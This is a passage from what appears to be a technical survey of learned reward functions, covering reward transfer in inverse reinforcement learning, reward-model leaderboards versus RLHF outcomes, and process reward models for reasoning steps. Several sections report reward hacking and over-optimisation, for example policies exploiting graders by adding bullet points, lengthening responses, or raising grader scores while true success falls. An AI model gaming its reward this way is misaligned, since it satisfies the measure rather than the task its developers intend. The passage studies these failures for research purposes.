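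That argument works when each action leads to one definite state. When transitions are random, it shows only that all actions give the same *average* $f$, and the theorem fails. A two-state environment from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour is a counterexample. The agent moves to the first state with probability 75% whatever it does, and the true reward is 1 in the second state. Since the expert's actions make no difference, the same reward with its sign reversed explains them equally well. Both rewards depend only on the state and the environment is decomposable, yet the reversed reward favors the opposite behavior in any environment where actions matter.

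*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a different counterexample and proposes a replacement condition. If $P$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy and $I$ is the identity matrix, then $P - I$ must have rank one less than the number of states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) argues that large environments satisfy this condition with high probability. But the condition isn't sufficient either, because the 75% environment satisfies it. The expert's actions have to affect which state comes next, and neither condition requires that.

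### Whether these rewards train new agents

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on a maze whose wall moves between training and testing, and on the ant with two front legs shrunk and disabled. In the maze, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. On the disabled ant, that version scored 130.3, while a policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy ant scored −58.8. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward got the ant moving but produced less than half that score.

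Gleave and colleagues later ran AIRL on the same kind of maze and got a much worse result. They also ran the relearning test with the wall in its original position.

| Reward | Agent trained with the reward | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
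| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look about as good as the true reward when judged by the performance of the agents trained alongside them. New agents trained on these rewards failed even with the wall in its original place, so a change in dynamics can't explain the failure. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable only on the transitions the original agent made. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't address that problem.

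It's unclear why Fu and colleagues had more success in the maze, but the choice of training algorithm may matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues show that soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that gives agents a bonus for acting randomly, can leave a term in the AIRL reward that depends on the expert's policy. They recommend using a different algorithm to learn the reward and soft actor-critic only to train the new agent.

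Other IRL methods do better on the relearning test. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) write that adversarial methods discard their rewards because a new policy can't train on them. Their own method uses a discriminator only to estimate how often the expert and the agent visit each state, and keeps the reward in a separate network. New agents trained from scratch on its rewards reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots, with one demonstration per robot. An older non-adversarial method, maximum entropy IRL, reached 79% to 96%. Ni and colleagues tested AIRL's reward only on HalfCheetah, where it produced −3%, though even the agent trained alongside it had reached only 19%. A reward that can train a new agent in the old environment may still transfer poorly to a new one, since on the disabled ant the two better methods scored 141.1 and 145.5, hardly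 more than AIRL.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

Demonstrations from a second environment can help when those from the first leave the reward ambiguous. In the two-room example, an expert in the rewired building presses green, and no reward for pressing red can explain both experts' choices. More generally, each environment has its own set of shaping terms that can be added to the reward without changing the expert's demonstrations. If the sets for two environments have only constants in common, demonstrations from both determine the reward up to a constant, and the inferred reward transfers to any dynamics.

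Earlier work had proved this for someone who knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it fails with a finite number of demonstrations. They pair the 75% environment with a second one in which a single action changes the odds very slightly. The two environments technically satisfy the condition, but the reversed reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, so limited data could not rule it out.

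They therefore measure how different two environments are by the angle $\theta$ between their sets of undetectable shaping terms (technically, the second principal angle). If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then under any dynamics a policy trained on that reward falls short of the best by at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

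where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound. A companion theorem covers a single expert and guarantees transfer only to dynamics close to the expert's own. Both theorems assume an expert with the right kind of randomness, who visits every state often enough.

The constants make the guarantee very weak in practice. In the usual version of the theory, with four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, one factor in the bound is $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe a worst case. In their experiment, they learned rewards from two experts in a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, then tested the rewards under a south wind and with the agent's controls shifted. With stronger winds, the two training environments differed more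 and the rewards transferred better, as the theory predicts.

Demonstrations are expensive, so the next problem is which environments to collect them in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing from a fixed list. It first cycles through the whole list until the reward estimate is reliable. After that, it always picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations each, the worst shortfall in any listed environment is at most of order

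$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related measure of noise. The length of the list affects only the first phase. For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term for whatever no listed environment can reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

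The experiments used sets of 100 small random mazes. Without the first phase, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The version with the first phase, which the theorem covers, caught up after about 60. The method often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

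In a second experiment, Villin and colleagues measured how much of the benefit came from having several environments and how much from choosing among them. They collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten environments and tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten were about equally different from each other, the worst shortfall was 0.182 with demonstrations from a single environment, 0.032 from cycling through all ten, and 0.029 from active choice, so nearly all the improvement came from using several environments. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others unusual, the figures were 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126, so choosing well mattered more. These environments are all small enough to solve exactly, and the theory assumes a reward that is linear in known features. Nobody has shown that the guarantee extends to neural-network rewards.

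### Comparing rewards without training a policy

All the tests so far require training a new policy, which is slow, and a bad result may be the fault of the training algorithm. Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one directly. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any shaping by replacing each reward $R$ with

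$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. If shaping has raised the potential of $s'$, the first term goes up and the second goes down by the same amount, and the other terms cancel in a similar way. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

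EPIC distance depends heavily on the transitions used to compute it. In the two-room example, with states and actions drawn uniformly at random, the distance between the true reward and the red-button reward is 0 on transitions from the original building and 1 on transitions from the rewired one. A team that measured EPIC only in the training environment would conclude that the red-button reward was perfect.

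Gleave and colleagues made the same point with a reward they called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot in the maze, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On transitions from random movement, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for the reward learned from preferences. But new agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, as badly as those trained with AIRL. Adding expert behaviour to the random movement produced transitions near the remote spot, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. EPIC did well on the rewards that weren't designed as counterexamples. Both AIRL rewards were much further from the true reward than the preference-based reward was, whichever transitions they used.

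EPIC also comes with a bound on *regret*, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward $\hat R$ instead of the true reward $R$:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R, \hat R).$$

$K$ measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make, and it is infinite if any are missing. The bound also holds in a new environment if the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies make there. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 1,600 before counting $K$ and the size of the reward, so the bound is useful only when the distance is very small.

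Two later measures take the environment's dynamics into account. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), by Wulfe and colleagues, removes shaping using only next states that the environment can produce, whereas EPIC also evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot occur. *STARC*, by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), defines a family of measures that also ignore any change to a reward that leaves each action's expected reward the same. These measures rescale what remains and then compute the distance. The paper compares EPIC, DARD and STARC with regret on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments.

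| Measure | Dynamics needed | Bound on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | no | upper | 0.778 |
| DARD | yes | none proved | 0.782 |
| STARC (a standard version) | yes | upper and lower | 0.856 |

STARC's two bounds mean that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance bounds this regret. But a STARC distance holds for only one environment, so a team planning to reuse a reward elsewhere has to recompute it with the target environment's dynamics. Estimates can also be poor outside small problems. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The measure still ranked four altered rewards in the expected order.

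All three measures take the true reward as an input. Benchmarks can supply it because a program defines it, but people use IRL when they can't write the reward down. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a careful stand-in from a large human dataset and comparing it with rewards learned at lower cost. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. But the stand-in is also a learned reward, and estimating $\epsilon$ requires reliable judgements about the behaviour that new policies will produce. They also suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest group that agrees. But rewards learned from the same demonstrations may agree because they all lack data on the same behaviour.

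## Ready-made reward models in language-model training

A team that trains a language model with RLHF can fit its own reward model or download one that someone else has trained. Downloading saves the cost of collecting preferences, but it means training a new policy on a frozen reward, the arrangement that failed in Hero and Private Eye. Unlike the Atari agents, which started with random moves, a language model can already write sensible text when training starts, and its training objective usually subtracts a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's responses become less like those of the model it started from. These two advantages keep the policy closer to familiar behaviour.

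### What a leaderboard score measures

Developers often pick a reward model from a public leaderboard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard based on 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and a reward model gets a point for scoring the good one highest, so guessing scores 25%. The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. The final score is the average over the six domains. The leading reward model at publication, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1.

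A reward model's leaderboard score mostly measures how well it ranks a fixed set of responses. During RLHF, the reward model scores responses from the current policy, which changes with every update. A high score is useful evidence about training only if accuracy on the fixed responses carries over to the policy's responses.

### Best-of-16 selection and PPO training

Malik and colleagues checked the leaderboard against two uses of a reward model. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The language model's weights don't change. The researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, and let 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' leaderboard scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen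 responses did. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered.

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models for training. They started from the same Tulu model and ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then scored the resulting policies on nine tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version that the institute had trained directly on preference data, without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

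| Reward models | Number | Leaderboard score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, with preference data that matches the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu models, with preference data from other prompts only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

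Among the nine well-matched reward models, a difference of almost 19 points on the leaderboard made no visible difference to the policy. The policy trained with the lowest-scoring reward model scored 60.2, and the policy trained with the highest-scoring one scored 59.8. The leaderboard did identify the deliberately bad reward models, which Malik and colleagues had trained on reversed preferences.

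The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, had the best leaderboard scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 selection, but they did badly in training. The one with the top leaderboard score raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5, about as much as a reward model with a leaderboard score of 22.1.

Some of the runs differ only in the model the reward model was built on, so the comparison is fairly clean. With the same combined preference data, learning rate and number of training passes, the policy scored 60.4 with a Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 and 55.8 with two Llama-based ones. With the Tulu preference data alone, it scored 59.5 and 60.3 with Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 with a Llama-based one. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Mismatched prompts lowered scores less, by between one and two points in the closest comparison.

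Best-of-N and PPO can disagree because they use the scores differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the candidates, which always come from the same unchanged model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking is optimal for best-of-N. Whatever the 16 candidates are, such a reward model picks the one that is truly best. In PPO, the size of the gaps between scores also affects how far each update moves the policy. Repeated updates can also lead the policy to responses it would hardly ever have written at the start, and nobody has checked how well the reward model ranks those.

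### How far the lineage finding goes

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise developers to train a new reward model from their own language model, using the recipe of the top reward model on the leaderboard rather than its finished weights. The new model can score lower on the leaderboard. The best Llama-based 8B reward model scored 72.8 and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2, but the Tulu-based ones were better for training the Tulu policy.

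"Lineage" here means more than a shared pretrained model. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their post-training, yet the loss appeared between them. Many developers would have assumed they were close enough to share a reward model. Reward models built on a later stage of the Tulu series worked fine, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9.

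The evidence is also thin, as it comes from one policy and three reward models that share a base. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because PPO is complicated to set up when the two models split text into tokens differently. The training runs included no reward model based on Qwen or Gemma, two families from other companies, so the experiment can't show whether a more distant base would do more harm.

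It's also unclear why the mismatch hurts. One possible reason is that reward models favour familiar text. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers grouped the reward models by preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), ten leading open reward models also differed in the human values they favoured, depending on their base model. A biased reward model could push a policy towards responses typical of another model, but neither paper traces a drop in task performance to these biases.

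### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues offer a more general reason why a good ranking can still make for poor training. They define *accuracy* as the share of response pairs that the reward model $r$ puts in the same order as the true reward $r_G$:

$$\text{acc}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

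The pairs can come from anywhere, including a benchmark. *Reward variance* depends on a particular policy $\pi$, because it measures how much the scores differ among the responses that policy tends to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

PPO and similar algorithms make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. When all the likely responses get nearly the same score, none is far from the average and the updates are tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the updates also can't grow quickly as training goes on. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

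$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a good response half the time and a fair one otherwise. Reward model A scores them +1 and −1, and reward model B scores them 0.1 and 0, so both rank the responses perfectly. A's scores average 0 and each lies 1 away from the average, so their variance is 1. B's scores average 0.05 and each lies 0.05 away, so their variance is 0.0025, which is 400 times smaller. The cube root of 400 is about 7.4, so the lower bound on training time is about 7.4 times larger with B, up to constants. A lower bound doesn't guarantee that training with A is fast.

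Rescaling B's scores may not fix the problem, even though multiplying them by 20 would make the gap as wide as A's. Developers routinely put reward models on a common scale, and Razin and colleagues did so in their experiments. Suppose B also gives −1 to gibberish, which this policy never writes. If the rescaling is based on a broad set of responses that includes gibberish, B's scores already look well spread out, and the good and fair responses stay close together. Stretching the scores further would also amplify the noise in each training update along with the signal, because the update is estimated from a limited sample of responses. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results.

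The gibberish case also shows why a reward model can suit one policy and not another. A weaker policy might write gibberish half the time and the good response half the time. B scores the gibberish −1 and the good response 0.1, so the variance is 0.3025, which is 121 times the variance for the stronger policy. With the same reward model, the bound on training time is therefore about five times smaller for the weaker policy.

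Razin and colleagues prove two stronger results for a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each possible response. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast if it scores one excellent response far above everything else. Second, two reward models can each give fast training for policies on which the other is arbitrarily slow. In their construction, each reward model gives a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that almost never writes the favoured response learns slowly because nearly all its responses get the same score.

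### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, since asking people to judge every policy would have been expensive. Five of the learned reward models started from the policy's own weights, so all five had the same lineage. They differed in how many of their training prompts came with pairs of the policy's own responses rather than pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The researchers built a sixth reward model by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

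| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A leaderboard built from UltraFeedback responses would rank the 0% model first among the five and the 100% model last, but the order is reversed on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on the public responses and low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

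After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the squeezed one, which had perfect accuracy but trained the policy slowly, lowers the correlations for accuracy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and gain aren't always negatively related. For the first couple of passes, a learned reward model increased true reward faster than training on the true reward did. The true reward had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gain from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

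A second experiment used four public reward models to train policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and the best reward model varied with the policy. The reward model with the lowest leaderboard score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward. The true reward didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate, so high variance doesn't help without reasonable accuracy.

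The source of a reward model's training responses also matters when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used a reward model built on Llama to train a Qwen3 policy. The policy's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on pairs of the policy's own responses, and 22.4% when it was trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, unchanged. The paper suggests that the extra data mainly taught the reward model surface features that an automated judge favours. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 both labelled the preferences and judged the win rates.

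In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up to Razin's paper from the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 13 reward models for each of four policies from three families. They argue that many ranking errors do no harm. If the policy almost never writes a response, a wrong score for it barely affects training. If a response scores below the policy's average, it tends to lose probability anyway, so its exact score matters little. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help, because a policy sometimes settles on a mediocre response it already writes often and takes a very long time to find a better one.

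They turned this into an adjusted accuracy that ignores a ranking error when all the bad responses score below the policy's average. Computing it requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain from training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. These correlations are far below the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-16. Newer benchmarks may predict results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks have.

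### Similar scores, different policies

Many recent reward models are *generative*, meaning that a language model compares two responses, usually writes out its reasons, and then gives a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores were within a point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1 and 74.7 on HelpSteer3, 87.9 and 88.5 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 on PPE-Preference). It then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

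Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the graders' written reasons. A grader can prefer the right response for a bad reason, which they call *spurious correctness*. For example, it can choose a kind reply to an upset user because the reply has bullet points, and a policy trained with that grader can then raise its reward by adding bullet points. They measure spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3 it was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

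Training a grader on verdicts alone can make this worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their own method, which rewards the grader only when both the verdict and the reasons are right, reached 76.3% accuracy with 29.2% spurious correctness. They report that graders trained with this method produced better policies.

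The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether other graders' reasons matched them, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini, and Gemini 3 Pro itself gets the best results on it. The researchers did check its decisions against human annotators. Second, both graders descend from Qwen models, but Qwen3-14B belongs to the same generation as the policy while RRM-32B comes from an older one, so lineage might explain some of the difference.

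Differences in lineage can't explain the results of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), where every grader and policy was a Qwen3 model and the task was writing short stories. Graders that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, graders that gave only a verdict produced the better policy, as rated by a larger reference grader. Similarly, within a single training run for a reasoning grader, a version saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a stronger policy than a later version at 82.3%.

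The reference grader was also a Qwen3 model that gave only verdicts, so its ratings may have been biased towards policies trained with similar graders. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the policies, it chose those from the verdict-only graders in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Highly rated policies could also behave strangely. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of the policy began with the same line.

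*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest, the policy mainly learned to write longer responses, a more familiar kind of exploitation. The largest kept length much more stable and gave the best results when the test controlled for style. Scores on the original RewardBench were a useful guide to quality overall, but a higher-scoring reward model didn't reliably produce a better policy.

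### Reward models from other families

No published study appears to have directly repeated Malik and colleagues' lineage comparison, but there is a good deal of evidence that reward models from other families can train a policy successfully.

The most useful evidence comes from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the policy) with seven different reward models. All seven raised its score on AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat quality, from 23.7 to between 41.2 and 72.3. The reward model closest to the policy, Skywork's Llama-based 8B model, raised it to 50.0, compared with 50.6 for a larger Skywork model based on Gemma and 51.7 for one from the InternLM2 family. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult prompts, all three slightly lowered the policy's score. Sharing a family with the policy brought no visible benefit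 on either test. The paper's own two reward models did best on both tests, except that the smaller one nearly tied with another reward model on AlpacaEval.

The results may disagree partly because the tests differ. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge chat responses, whereas most of Malik and colleagues' nine tasks have answers that a program can check. A mismatched reward model could improve a policy's style while making its maths or factual accuracy worse.

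Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a ready-made reward model at a larger scale. The policy came from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and the reward model, used in the final stage of training, was based on Qwen3. That stage raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The team put this stage last partly to limit the policy's exposure to a learned preference reward, the easiest kind to exploit. The gain shows that a mismatched reward model can help, but the team didn't try one built on GLM, so it is unknown whether a matched one would have helped more.

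A frozen grader can also stay accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy with a frozen judge model whose reward is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared this estimate with the answer key for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run. At each of the 100 training steps, the average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The judge's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.956. This was a short run with a small policy, on questions with known answers. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a team wanting to run the same check would have to pay people to judge the policy's responses during training.

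## Graders of reasoning steps and the model whose success they predict

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas the reward models in the previous section score a whole response. Developers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, to drop unpromising partial solutions during a search, or to supply rewards in training. Training one requires a label for every step, and paying people to check each line of a proof or calculation is expensive.

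The usual substitute is to let a language model finish the solution. The model receives the problem and the solution up to some step, then writes $N$ continuations. A program counts the number $K$ that reach the known answer. The step's *soft* label is the fraction $K/N$, and its *hard* label is 1 if any continuation reaches the answer and 0 if none does.

Let $q^{\pi}$ be the probability that model $\pi$ reaches the right answer from a given partial solution. The soft label is a noisy estimate of $q^{\pi}$. With 16 continuations and a true probability of 50%, its standard error is 0.125, so a second batch of continuations could easily produce a different label, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out. More continuations reduce this noise, but the label still depends on $\pi$ as well as on the step, because a strong model can finish or correct solutions that a weak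 one can't.

Hard labels, which mark a step as positive if at least one try succeeds, hide part of this dependence. With eight tries, a model that succeeds 30% of the time gets a positive label 94% of the time, so its labels mostly match those of a model that succeeds 90% of the time. But a model that succeeds 2% of the time gets a positive label only 15% of the time.

### Splitting the error in two

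Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two reasons why a grader's score $r$ can be wrong. Let $\pi_1$ be the model that produced the labels and $\pi_2$ the model that now uses the grader. Then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \underbrace{\big[r - q^{\pi_1}\big]}_{\text{grader error}} + \underbrace{\big[q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}\big]}_{\text{policy gap}}.$$

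This always holds, since it only subtracts and adds back $q^{\pi_1}$. The grader error is how far the score is from what the grader was trained to predict. The policy gap doesn't contain $r$, so better training on $\pi_1$'s labels can't reduce it.

Suppose $\pi_1$, the labelling model, succeeds from some step 90% of the time and $\pi_2$ succeeds 30% of the time. A grader that is perfect for $\pi_1$ predicts 0.9, which is 0.6 too high for $\pi_2$. A poor grader that predicts 0.5 is 0.4 too low for $\pi_1$ but only 0.2 too high for $\pi_2$. Anyone who tested both graders only with $\pi_1$ would pick the one that is less accurate for $\pi_2$.

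Scores that are too high do no harm to a search if they leave the order of the options unchanged. But the order can change too:

| Partial solution | $\pi_1$ succeeds | $\pi_2$ succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Short route with a difficult integral | 90% | 30% |
| Long route with simple arithmetic | 80% | 60% |

A perfect grader for $\pi_1$ keeps the short route, which halves $\pi_2$'s chance of success. On a finished solution the policy gap is zero, because the answer is already right or wrong. A grader built for another model should therefore do less harm when choosing among finished solutions than when guiding search, although many methods average the scores of all the steps, which reintroduces the gap.

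### What Qiao and colleagues measured

Their experiments use maths problems with pictures. They built a grader on InternVL3-8B, an open model that reads images and text, and trained it on a public dataset with labels from the older InternVL2.5 series. They measured its errors against labels from the same dataset that were held out from training. On a type of problem used in training, the errors were spread around zero. On Geometry3K, which they had left out of training, the errors were much larger.

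To examine the policy gap, they had a weak model, InternVL2.5-2B, complete each partial solution 16 times, and compared its success rate with the grader's score. The scores were too high on average for familiar geometry problems, and by a wider margin for MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark.

This comparison gives the total error for the weak model, which combines the grader error and the policy gap. On the familiar problems, the grader error probably averages out near zero, so most of the bias should come from the gap. On MathVision, the grader error could be large as well. Separating the two would require the labelling model and the weak model to continue from the same partial solutions. The paper shows these results only as histograms and does not report the size of either part.

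A further experiment gives better evidence that the source of the labels matters. Qiao and colleagues' own method trains 20 scoring heads on four-fifths of the data and uses the remaining fifth to learn which heads to trust. They measured the accuracy of the predictions with the *Brier score*, here the average squared difference between the predicted and actual success rates. For InternVL3-8B, the Brier score improved from 0.173 with the dataset's original labels on that last fifth to 0.123 with labels InternVL3-8B produced itself. The accuracy of best-of-16 selection, which chooses among finished solutions, rose only from 56.5% to 56.75%.

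The method also gives more weight to the heads with lower scores, on the assumption that the target model is weaker than the labelling model. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that this one-sided correction works best when most errors are overestimates, and that the right strength varies with the dataset and the model.

### Training an agent on a grader's scores

In reinforcement learning, $\pi_2$ starts identical to $\pi_1$ and moves away from it with every update. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a small Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the current agent played 10,000 games, a grader learned to predict how often the agent succeeded after each action, and the agent then trained on the grader's scores. After three rounds, success on unseen tasks had risen from 64.9%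 to 88.1%.

The grader is frozen within each round. In one run, the scores it gave on validation tasks kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then, after about 400 training steps, fell to 70%. Choudhury also trained several graders on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together, so comparing them did not reveal the problem. The frozen Atari rewards failed similarly.

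The policy gap alone probably doesn't explain why scores rise while success falls, because it makes scores too low as long as the agent is better than the one that produced the labels. More likely, the agent has learned actions that the grader overrates, which is grader error. Choudhury's method limits this by penalising each new agent for moving away from the agent that produced the latest labels, rather than from the original one.

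Choudhury also let the agents use the grader's scores to choose each action from 16 candidates. The paper reports that having more candidates helped later agents less, partly because of over-optimisation and partly because those agents had less room to improve.

| Agent | Grader's labels from | Success without grader | Success with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the same agent | 64.9% | 67.9% |
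| After round 1 | original agent | 73.9% | 84.3% |
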